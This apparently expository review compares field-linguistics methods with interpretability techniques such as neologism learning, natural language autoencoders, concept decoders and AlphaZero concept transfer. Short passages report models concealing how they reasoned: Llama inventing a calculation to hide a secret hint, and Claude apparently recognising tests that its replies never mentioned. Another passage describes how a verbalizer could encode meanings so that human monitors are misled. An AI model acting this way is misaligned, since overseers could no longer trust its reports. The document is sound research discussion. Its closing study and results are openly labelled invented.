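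In an early experiment, Hewitt's team asked Gemma for synonyms of a word it had learned from single-sentence answers. One of its suggestions was "lack". Hewitt recalls in the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that the team first took this for a failure. But when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its recipe for tiramisu was little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened the median reply of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

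Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because the model responds to them similarly even though people see no connection in meaning. Hewitt adds that asking Gemma for a "single-sentence" answer did not produce the same terse tone. In that respect, "lack" was a better description of what the model had learned than the researchers' label.

Plug-in evaluation replaces the new word in the prompt with the model's description of it. The score is the share of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples that this replacement closes. The model's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training answers 1.2. With "lack" in the prompt, the average was 15.8, so "lack" closed (42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2), or 65%, of the gap.

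The researchers then did this for seven properties. Besides synonyms, they collected longer descriptions by asking Gemma twelve open questions about each new word and having Gemini summarize the answers as an instruction.

| Property of the answers | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
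| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to help | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did well for most properties, which is good evidence that Gemma could put some of what it had learned into words. But a description can produce the right behaviour without giving the right meaning. The description for wrong answers told Gemma, among other things, to reply with a random word or string of characters and to make spelling mistakes. Its score of 127% means the replies were even more wrong than the training examples. Gibberish is a wrong answer to almost any question, but wrong answers can also be coherent.

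Some of the odd synonyms may come from the words used to start the training. The researchers started from the embedding of an existing word rather than from random numbers. They started the word for frequent use of "like" from "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", which had almost no effect. The word for wrong answers also started from "single", and its synonyms included "small" and "tiny". Repeating the training from several starting words would show which synonyms depend on the starting word.

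Neologism learning shows how a model interprets a set of examples, but the researcher chooses the examples, so the model may not have previously used the distinction they illustrate. However, the property the examples share does not need an everyday name. In one test, the shared property was that a stronger Gemini model assigned the answer a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma gave such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. The test measured whether the word produced such answers, not whether Gemma could explain the word.

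### Translating activations into English

Another approach is to record a model's activations first and translate them afterwards, so that questioning the model can't change them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone.

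They score the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

To start the training, Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at random points and wrote what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. The researchers trained both copies on these summaries, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then rewarded the verbalizer for texts from which the reconstructor could rebuild the activation, with a penalty for drifting too far from its initial style. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled even as the score rose. The reconstruction score does not require English, so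 the English comes from the initial training on summaries and the penalty.

The resulting texts have helped researchers debug a model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The verbalizer's texts mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

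Researchers can also edit the verbalizer's text and test whether the model's output changes. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a line rhyming with "grab it", the text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is better evidence than the text alone, because the edit could have left the output unchanged.

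### Why a good reconstruction can be a bad description

The verbalizer and the reconstructor are much like the director and the matcher in the linguists' picture game. Two players can find the right card using a nickname that describes it badly. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

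*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can show that a verbalizer's words have their usual meanings. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "cat" and "dog" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. The score would stay the same, but a person would read about the wrong animal. The same holds for any other code that consistently changes what words stand for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a code in their own autoencoders, since paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

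False statements are common even without a code. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) compares an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B trained in the normal way with one that started from deliberately false summaries. The second scored 0.68, against 0.70 for the first, although a judge model rated 99.3% of its claims implausible. Even in the normal autoencoder, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the reward stage. One likely reason false claims can accompany a high score is that both autoencoders usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and the reconstructor relies heavily on that quotation.

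The training did remove some irrelevant material. Zhang and Turner added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every initial summary, and it disappeared early in the reward stage. Because the sentence was always the same, it took up space without helping to tell activations apart. A false statement that varies with the passage can help tell them apart, so the reward doesn't favor removing it.

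*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a passage stated that a singer's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the verbalizer's text offered three other names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Both surnames resemble the real one, which may have helped the reconstructor. In four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, the source passage contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the verbalizer's claims. Yet a judge model that saw only the verbalizer's text could pick the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

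The texts are therefore informative, but mostly about the general subject. Denamganaï tested this by writing a true account of a conversation and several false ones that changed one or two details. A judge model then ranked the accounts using the verbalizer's text. On a scale where 0% is no better than with shuffled texts and 100% is a perfect ranking, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. It scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. Matching a text to its conversation was much easier.

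The reconstruction score can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues imagine an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A text that narrows it down to left or right is informative, but the reconstructor can output only one answer, and left and right cancel out, so its best expected score is no higher than without the text. They therefore trained a reconstructor to remove noise added to a copy of the activation, a task where ruling out up and down does help. In three models, this kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth of unsupported claims.

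Claims about the model's own thinking are harder to check than claims about a passage. In 10 of 16 sets of test questions, the verbalizer's texts suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized a test in more than 5% of cases. In seven of those sets, the model's replies never mentioned such a suspicion. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate, but Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that responded only to artificial prompts or a test format would change in the same way. Devbunova found the same ambiguity in probes, and fluent descriptions of what the model "believes" do not resolve it.

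### Predicting behaviour through a list of concepts

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a system to predict text instead of rebuilding activations. Its encoder turns each activation of Llama-3.1-8B into a short list of concepts, and its decoder uses that list to answer questions. The encoder scores 32,768 directions for each token and keeps the top 16. The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small number of added weights.

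In the first stage of training, the researchers cut web text into three pieces of 16 tokens each. Llama processed the first two, the encoder processed Llama's activations for the second, and the decoder had to predict the third. In the second stage, they fixed the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumed about a user, such as whether the user was married. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to pass on information useful for many questions.

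The researchers score the decoder by how often its answers are right on topics left out of training. For the encoder, another model describes each concept from its strongest examples, and the researchers score how well the description predicts the concept's activity in new text. These descriptions have the same weakness as the labels for sparse autoencoder features, because they start from the clearest cases.

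One test gave Llama the answer to a question about a large prime number and called it a top-secret shortcut. When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever calculation. The decoder revealed the hint much more often than Llama did. But Llama had relied on the hint in all of these cases, so the decoder could have succeeded just by detecting that a hint was present. Denamganaï compared answers with and without a hint to find out when the hint had changed the answer. A probe could detect from the activations whether it had, but the natural language autoencoders' texts never mentioned the hint.

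In another test, Llama refused 50 harmful requests, and its refusals usually cited the user's safety. The researchers asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts. Huang and colleagues treat this as independent support, but it is weak because the question suggested self-interest and the description also covered full stops and references to future events. It would help to know how often the same concept is active when Llama answers harmless requests.

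The evidence is stronger for an arithmetic mistake. Llama often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of such cases, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90%. Meng and colleagues had already found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error, which is causal evidence for the same explanation.

Good predictions do not guarantee that Llama itself uses the 16 concepts, because the decoder is also a language model and can fill gaps with its own knowledge of how text continues. Huang and colleagues say their directions are useful because they provide a summary that people can inspect and the decoder can build on, not because they are the "true" structure of the network.

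### Which parts of monolingual fieldwork transfer?

Researchers can give a model varied inputs and record its activations before they ask it anything, much as Pike used his leaves and stones. Translation comes afterwards, as in Bowern's compromise. This order avoids the disturbance that Martorell and Bianchi measured. Unlike linguists, researchers can also return a model to exactly the same point in a conversation and ask a different question.

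The field linguist's method of learning a word by using it partly works with a model. A researcher can try a word such as "lack" in many prompts, predict the replies, and revise the gloss when a prediction fails. But the model will not usually correct the researcher as a villager corrects a learner, and it may go along with a misused word, so the researcher has to look for failures on purpose. For example, if "lack" means "terse", asking for a "lack" answer should shorten a poem as well as a recipe, and should not make the answer sadder or less accurate.

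Of the field linguist's methods, checking a guess by its effects transfers best to models. Plug-in evaluation does this with prompts, and changing "rabbit" to "mouse" did it with activations. Both tests are more useful when they compare close alternatives. For example, if a description states that a model suspects it is being tested, a researcher could rebuild activations from that description and from one that mentions only an exam format, then see which edit changes the model's behaviour as the description predicts.

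The method of working without a human language transfers only partly to models. The models learned from human text, Claude's summaries shaped what the verbalizers write, and people or other models name the concepts in the decoders. Even "lack" is an English word. Monolingual fieldwork also brings in the linguist's own language, as Thomas points out, but the speaker's language exists independently of it. A language model has no separate community of speakers whose conversations a researcher could overhear.

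A model may also be unable to put some of what it does into words. Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a small set of patterns in Claude that it can use flexibly for many tasks. When the researchers blocked these patterns, Claude could still speak fluently, recall simple facts and use correct grammar. People also follow grammatical rules that they cannot state, and linguists work those rules out from what speakers say and which sentences they accept. To study what a model cannot put into words, researchers will have to rely more on its behaviour and activations than on its explanations.

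## Could a model use a category that people have no concept for?

A model may have no word for one of its categories because people have none either. One possibility is that people have the category but no name for it. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian speakers have to choose between "goluboy" for lighter blue and "siniy" for darker blue. English speakers call both "blue" but can see the difference. Gemma's use of "lack" for terse answers was probably similar, since people recognize the terseness once they read the replies.

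People may instead lack the category but be able to learn it with effort. An English speaker can learn to use "kkita" from enough examples, although linguists still disagree about its definition. The most extreme possibility is a category that no person could grasp, however good the examples and explanations. This is much harder to establish, because even if everyone who tries to learn a category fails, the examples may have been poor or the time too short. One person's success is enough to show that people can learn it.

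### Why researchers keep finding familiar concepts

Pierucci and colleagues use the term xeno-representation for a distinction that a model represents and uses but that has no adequate counterpart among human concepts. New combinations of familiar ideas don't count, such as a mermaid, which anyone who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand. Pierucci and colleagues are less clear about whether people could acquire the missing concept. In one place they describe it as something humans are "incapable of representing", and in another they hope that researchers will eventually understand such representations. The term therefore seems to cover these categories whether or not people could learn them.

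Pierucci and colleagues begin with a puzzle, which they compare to Fermi's question about why we see no sign of aliens. A neural network could organize information in an enormous number of ways, yet researchers keep finding refusal, sentiment and other things that people already have words for. They answer that the methods favour such results. Probes need human labels, and even when a method needs no labels, researchers usually judge it by whether people can name what it finds.

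This removes one reason for thinking that models have only human concepts, but it isn't evidence that they have others. Methods that don't use labels provide slightly more evidence, because they leave a small share of dimensions and neurons unexplained, and some of these may be unfamiliar concepts. But an unfamiliar category can also have a familiar name, like the "animal" dimension that included cages, so there may be more unfamiliar concepts than the unexplained share suggests.

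### Locating a representation without interpreting it

Researchers can locate a representation before they can say what it means. They can refer to it by its coordinates or the procedure that finds it, and study its effects. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that is active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "Violated expectation" roughly fits all four, but the model might be using a more exact distinction that includes some surprises and leaves out others for no reason people can see.

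Under one proposal, a structure in a model must meet three conditions to be a candidate for a category that people have no concept for. Researchers must be able to find it in different contexts, changing it must have specific, repeatable effects, and attempts to describe it must give weak or inconsistent results while the structure stays the same.

To test for specific effects, researchers would compare the change with random changes of a similar size, since any large change might disrupt the model. They would also choose the candidate and the predicted effect on one set of data and test them on another. Otherwise, someone who tries enough combinations will find a striking one by chance. The strength of the evidence could then be expressed as a Bayes factor,

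P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₀),

where D is the experimental results. H₀ explains them by context and general disruption, and H₁ adds an effect specific to the candidate. If the results are 20 times as probable under H₁, the factor is 20. The effect itself can be something quite odd, such as a higher chance that the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter a.

The condition about descriptions is the weakest of the three. Descriptions may fail because the concept is unfamiliar, because the structure mixes several ordinary concepts, or because the examples were badly chosen. English speakers describing "kkita" using only "in" and "on" would contradict each other too. Researchers should first check whether the candidate splits into parts with separate effects, and whether people can learn it from examples.

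So far there are no real candidates to test. Pierucci and colleagues name more than a dozen kinds of xeno-representation, but all their examples are hypothetical. One kind, the "echoid", would make words far apart in a text more likely to share a feature of their spelling. They acknowledge that people could describe this completely, so it is only a category without a name.

### More properties than descriptions

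Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that a model's possible distinctions outnumber the descriptions people could give. They treat a property as the set of internal states that have it. A description is a finite string of symbols, so we can put all descriptions in a numbered list, ordered by length and then alphabetically. If there are infinitely many states, some properties have no description on the list.

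A theorem of Georg Cantor implies that a list of descriptions can leave out some properties of a model's states. We can number the descriptions 1, 2, 3 and so on, number some of the states to match, and define a new property one state at a time. State 1 has the new property exactly when it lacks the property in description 1, state 2 has it exactly when it lacks the property in description 2, and so on. The new property differs from every property on the list for at least one state, so none of the descriptions fits it.

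A real network has finitely many states, because a computer stores each number with limited precision. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total, so there are N = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible states and 2ᴺ possible properties. We could in principle describe any property by listing its states, so Cantor's theorem no longer gives a property without a description. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and argue instead that many of the descriptions would be too long to use. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ descriptions of at most k bits, so most of the 2ᴺ properties need descriptions of roughly N bits.

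But the model cannot use most of those properties either. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers learned in training, and they fit in a file of about 16 gigabytes, which is tiny compared with N bits. Any distinction the model draws in its computation has a description not much longer than this file, such as "run this program and check whether this neuron's value is above 2".

Such a description explains nothing, but it shows that the counting argument does not apply to trained networks, because a network could not compute a property that has no description of manageable length. Pierucci and colleagues themselves leave it to experiment whether any distinctions a model has learned to use are beyond human concepts. The practical question is whether a distinction also has a description short and clear enough for a person to understand.

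### The conjecture that people can understand what matters

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish machine concepts that people could learn from "alien concepts", which no one could translate into human terms. They conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to how models behave, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important to a model's behaviour, and its weak form holds that they can understand most of it. The principle assumes people have plenty of time, good explanations, and aids such as external memory.

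Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can run, given enough time and memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that intelligences capable of explanation might be universal in a similar way. They limit the claim to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which they leave for others to define.

They say that they offer no arguments that the principle is true. They argue that interpretability needs at least the weak form, because researchers could not explain a model whose important concepts were mostly alien. This explains why researchers would want the principle to be true, but it is not evidence for the principle.

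The comparison with computers does not help much, because a person with a pencil and unlimited time could carry out every calculation in Llama-3.1-8B without understanding what any of it was for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out that researchers already know every number in a network and still do not understand it. The strong form is also hard to refute until someone defines the complexity class, since its defenders could say that any incomprehensible model falls outside that class.

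Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts the listener already has. An expert might therefore be able to learn a concept that seems alien to most people, so a fair test should include experts.

### Do independently trained models converge?

If models with different designs and training data arrived at the same concepts, those concepts would be less likely to be accidents of training. They might reflect the world the data describe, so people might already share them or be able to learn them. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models are converging on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable.

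One test compares a vision model with a language model on the same pictures and captions. For each picture, researchers find the ten other pictures with the most similar activations in the vision model. They also find the ten captions closest to that picture's caption in the language model, then count how many picture-caption pairs appear in both lists. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) used 1,024 captioned pictures, so two unrelated models would agree on about 1% of the neighbours (10/1,023) by chance.

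Researchers also use measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all the items at once. Gröger and colleagues found that CKA tends to give large models higher scores. Scores rise with the number of dimensions in the activations, even when two models are unrelated. Researchers usually report the score for the best-matching pair of layers, one from each model, so models with more layers also have more chances of a high score.

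To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues randomly reassigned the captions to the pictures about 200 times and recalculated the best match each time. They counted only the part of the real score above a threshold that random pairings rarely exceed. Over 204 pairs of models, the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but found little evidence that the models' overall arrangements are converging.

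Two later studies complicate this conclusion. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that models also agree on a global structure, the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the items with the smallest possible total length of links. They agreed less on exact distances. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the links that two models' trees share connect an item to its nearest neighbour. The tree therefore mostly repeats the local measure.

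Shi and colleagues also found that correcting for taking the best layers can itself remove a trend. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They regard global convergence as an open question.

Agreement on neighbours also depends on how many items researchers use. Another 2026 study, *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that agreement collapsed in larger collections. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to finer comparisons. In a small collection, the ten pictures nearest to a picture of a dog might be the other dogs. In a collection with thousands of dogs, models agree only if they place the same few dogs nearest to it.

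The evidence for local convergence is fairly strong, but it does little to show whether people could understand what the models share. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on a distinction that no one can interpret. The models also learned from texts that people wrote and photographs that people took, and this common source may be why they agree. Differences between models aren't good evidence of alien concepts either. GLM4.1V and Qwen2.5 divide up the blues differently, but people can understand both divisions.

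### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so it avoids the problem of a common source. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) still found that many of its internal representations corresponded closely to human chess concepts. Human players and AlphaZero presumably arrived at these concepts separately because they were solving the same problem. This is good evidence for overlap, but the researchers were looking for concepts that people already had.

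Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. For a given position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference. To find it, they looked for a direction v in the network's activations by solving

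minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t,

where zₜ⁺ is the activation at step t of the preferred line and zₜ⁻ is the activation at the same step of a rejected line. The direction must therefore score the preferred line at least as high all the way along. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the total size of the numbers in v, keeps most of them at or near zero. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.

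This step uses no human labels. To favour concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training, Schut and colleagues used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of it disagreed about the best move.

They then checked whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students that trained on a concept's positions improved more than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

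The researchers then measured the novelty of the remaining concepts. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its direction more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This eliminated another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

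The novelty test compares games rather than players' knowledge, so a concept that grandmasters understand but seldom get to use could also pass. The grandmasters' reactions are therefore a useful separate check. They called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural".

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. They first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named or described a concept, so the grandmasters had to learn from examples. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

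| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, since the changes across concepts imply at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice 0.3.

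For one concept, a grandmaster's score rose from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4. In an early puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king's position enough for White to sacrifice the queen later for two less valuable pieces. In another puzzle, AlphaZero prepared to push a pawn away from its own king.

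Players already knew the separate ideas, such as provoking a weakness, but found the combination surprising. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious what the puzzles have in common. The grandmaster may have learned to use a category that nobody can yet define.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes another concept, which involved putting space and active pieces ahead of winning back material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the training but missed it in another puzzle afterwards. The researchers think the concept may need more examples. They also noticed that after training, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose a different one, so the scores could understate what the grandmasters had learned.

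However, the grandmasters may have learned only to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely for players who already search for unusual ideas. To test it, a second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. The study included a control of this kind for the student networks but not for the grandmasters, so it is only modest evidence that people can learn specific concepts from a machine.

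The study could not have found a concept that no one can learn, because the researchers discarded every candidate they could not teach to the student network. Many of the discarded candidates were probably either familiar or useful in only one position, but some may have been too difficult for the student.

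## How would a study built on field methods work, and where does the comparison fail?

Researchers could combine the methods of field linguistics and interpretability in a single study. They could test, for example, whether a language model sorts statements mainly by whether they are true, by how someone came to know them, or by how commonly people assert them. Nobody has run the study described here, and its results are invented, but findings from named studies are real.

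The three ways of sorting are easy to confuse. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that models encode as consistency with most of their training examples, which is close to being commonly asserted. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, worry that the label "true" largely overlaps with labels such as "widely believed by experts", so a probe trained on one might detect the other.

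### Languages that mark how a speaker knows

English speakers can use words like "apparently" to show how they know something, but the grammar does not require it. Many other languages have evidentials, grammatical markers for the source of a speaker's information. De Haan's *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality* reports them in 237 of the 418 languages sampled. Of these, 166 mark only indirect evidence, such as hearsay or inference, and 71 mark direct evidence as well.

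Turkish has a pair of past-tense endings. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) gives the examples "Ahmet Ali'yi gördü" and "Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş". Both mean "Ahmet saw Ali", but the second suggests that the speaker heard about it or worked it out.

Tariana, a language of northern Brazil, has five evidentials, which mark whether a speaker saw something, sensed it in another way, inferred it from visible traces, assumed it or was told it. In *Speaking about knowledge*, Aikhenvald (2023) explains that Tariana speakers who feel sick use the nonvisual form because they cannot see a feeling, but use the visual form if they watch someone else vomit. Evidentials have no direct connection with truth, and people can lie by choosing the wrong one. A few languages also have an evidential for what everybody knows, so grammar can mark something close to commonness.

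### Building the kit

The researcher starts with 200 short claims, 50 of each of four kinds.

| Example | Truth | How often people assert it |
|---|---|---|
| Ice floats on water | True | Often |
| A candle floats on water | True | Rarely |
| Lightning never strikes the same place twice | False | Often |
| A brick floats on water | False | Rarely |

Each claim appears with three sources: "According to what Ana saw", "According to what Ana was told" and "According to what Ana worked out". This gives an etic grid of 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 cells with 50 statements each, or 600 in total. The wording "Ana saw that" would not work because it implies the claim is true. The researcher also has to decide what "heard" means, since Tariana speakers distinguish hearing an event from being told about it, and of these two the kit covers only being told.

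The researcher estimates how common a claim is by counting the passages in a large body of text that assert it, leaving out those that deny it. The researcher also checks which claims the model can judge correctly. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds the label "neither" to "true" and "false". That label might fit some rare claims, if the model has no information about them.

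Another check is whether the answer can be predicted from the wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains classifiers on only the words of each statement and finds that they do little better than guessing on most of the datasets used for truth probes. But wording can still mislead a probe. When the training statements used "larger than" and the test statements used "smaller than", the word classifier got every answer wrong, and published probes on models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters scored only 7% and 55%.

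The wording of the sentences in the kit should not predict whether they are true, but it does perfectly predict the source of the information, because "saw" and "told" are different words. Later tests therefore have to separate source from wording.

### Recording first and naming later

The researcher shows the model three statements at a time and asks for the odd one out, without mentioning truth, source or commonness. Each question starts a new conversation. No set contains two versions of the same claim, since the model would probably group them together. That leaves about 35 million possible sets, so the researcher tests only a sample. The researcher also records the model's activation at the end of each statement, runs a clustering program on the activations, and saves the clusters without naming them.

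The next step is to calculate how much of the distance between activations each factor explains. Let x be the activation for one statement and m the average over all 600. The total spread is

D = Σ‖x − m‖²,

which equals the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of statements, divided by 600. If mₛ is the average for the 200 statements with source s, the part that source explains is

D(source) = 200 × Σ‖mₛ − m‖².

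For example, if D is 1,000 and the three source averages lie at squared distances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 from m, source explains 200 × 0.9 = 180, or 18% of D. The shares for the three factors, their combinations and the remaining differences add up to 100% because every cell has 50 statements.

In the invented results below, the last two columns show how often the model kept two statements together in the odd-one-out task. The average over all pairs is one in three.

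| Factor | Share of activation distance | Kept together if they match | Kept together if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 3% | 35% | 32% |
| Source | 18% | 45% | 28% |
| Commonness | 9% | 38% | 29% |

Combinations of factors explain another 4%, and other differences between the statements, such as their topics, explain 66%. Even the 3% for truth is unlikely to be chance, because if the researcher shuffled the truth labels among the 200 claims, truth would explain at most about 0.5% on average.

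Source leads on both measures, but a factor can account for more of the distance without mattering more to the model. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to classify its inputs by an easy feature and a hard one, and it learned both perfectly. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation and the hard one only about 5%. Truth could therefore matter as much as source in the invented results.

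Distances can also change while the encoded information stays the same. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four artificial neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Turning the neurons' preferred directions by 45 degrees changes the similarity of two perpendicular directions from 0 to 0.5, although a simple readout can recover the direction perfectly in both cases. The researcher therefore tests source first but keeps the other factors.

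### Testing the leading factor

The first controlled contrast removes words such as "saw" and "told", which give away the source. The researcher writes short stories that all end with "The ferry had left." In one, Ana stands on the pier as the ferry pulls away; in another, a friend phones her; in a third, she finds the pier empty. The researcher records the activation at the end of that last sentence. A probe trained on the kit identifies the source in 70% of the stories, compared with 33% for guessing, so the activation reflects more than those words.

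But people usually trust what they have seen more than what they have heard, so the probe might be detecting reliability. Karakaş and Şimşek found that reliability matters even in a language that marks source. They asked 75 Turkish speakers to complete sentences in which the information came from someone else. Among the answers that used one of the two endings, 68% had the direct one when the source was trustworthy, such as a text message from the town council, and 52% had it when the source was less trustworthy, such as the woman next door.

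The researcher therefore varies source and reliability separately. In some cases Ana sees the ferry leave in clear weather or thinks she glimpses it through fog. In others she learns of its departure from the ferry company or from a rumour. In the invented results, the clear sighting and the company's announcement produce similar activations, as do the glimpse and the rumour. Reliability was not in the original grid, but it explains these groups better than source does.

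The researcher next tests whether the model uses either distinction by asking how likely it is that Ben, who arrived at noon, missed the ferry. The researcher asks about a ferry instead of using the kit's ice example because the model cannot know about this ferry from its training. It already knows whether ice floats, so Ana's evidence would hardly affect its answer.

There is evidence that wording of this kind affects models. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models new information about everyday scenes, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 test configurations, the models' probability estimates moved 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less with the second wording. This comparison does not separate source from reliability either, because an anonymous "someone" is not a very reliable source.

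For the intervention, the researcher calculates a source direction (the average activation for seeing minus the average for being told) and a reliability direction (reliable minus unreliable). The researcher then adds each to the activations for the rumour and asks two questions. Without the intervention, the model's estimate that Ben missed the ferry is 20 points higher for the company's announcement than for the rumour.

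| Direction added to the rumour | Rise in the estimate that Ben missed the ferry | Answers that Ana saw the ferry leave |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 2% |
| Random, same size | 1 point | 3% |
| Source | 3 points | 61% |
| Reliability | 14 points | 4% |

On these invented figures, the model uses source to answer a question about how Ana knows, and mainly reliability to judge what follows from her information. The second question, about Ben, is more informative because a model can describe a distinction in words without otherwise using it.

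### What other results would have meant

If the model sorted by source itself, the glimpse through fog would have stayed close to the clear sighting, and the source direction would have had the larger effect on the estimate about Ben.

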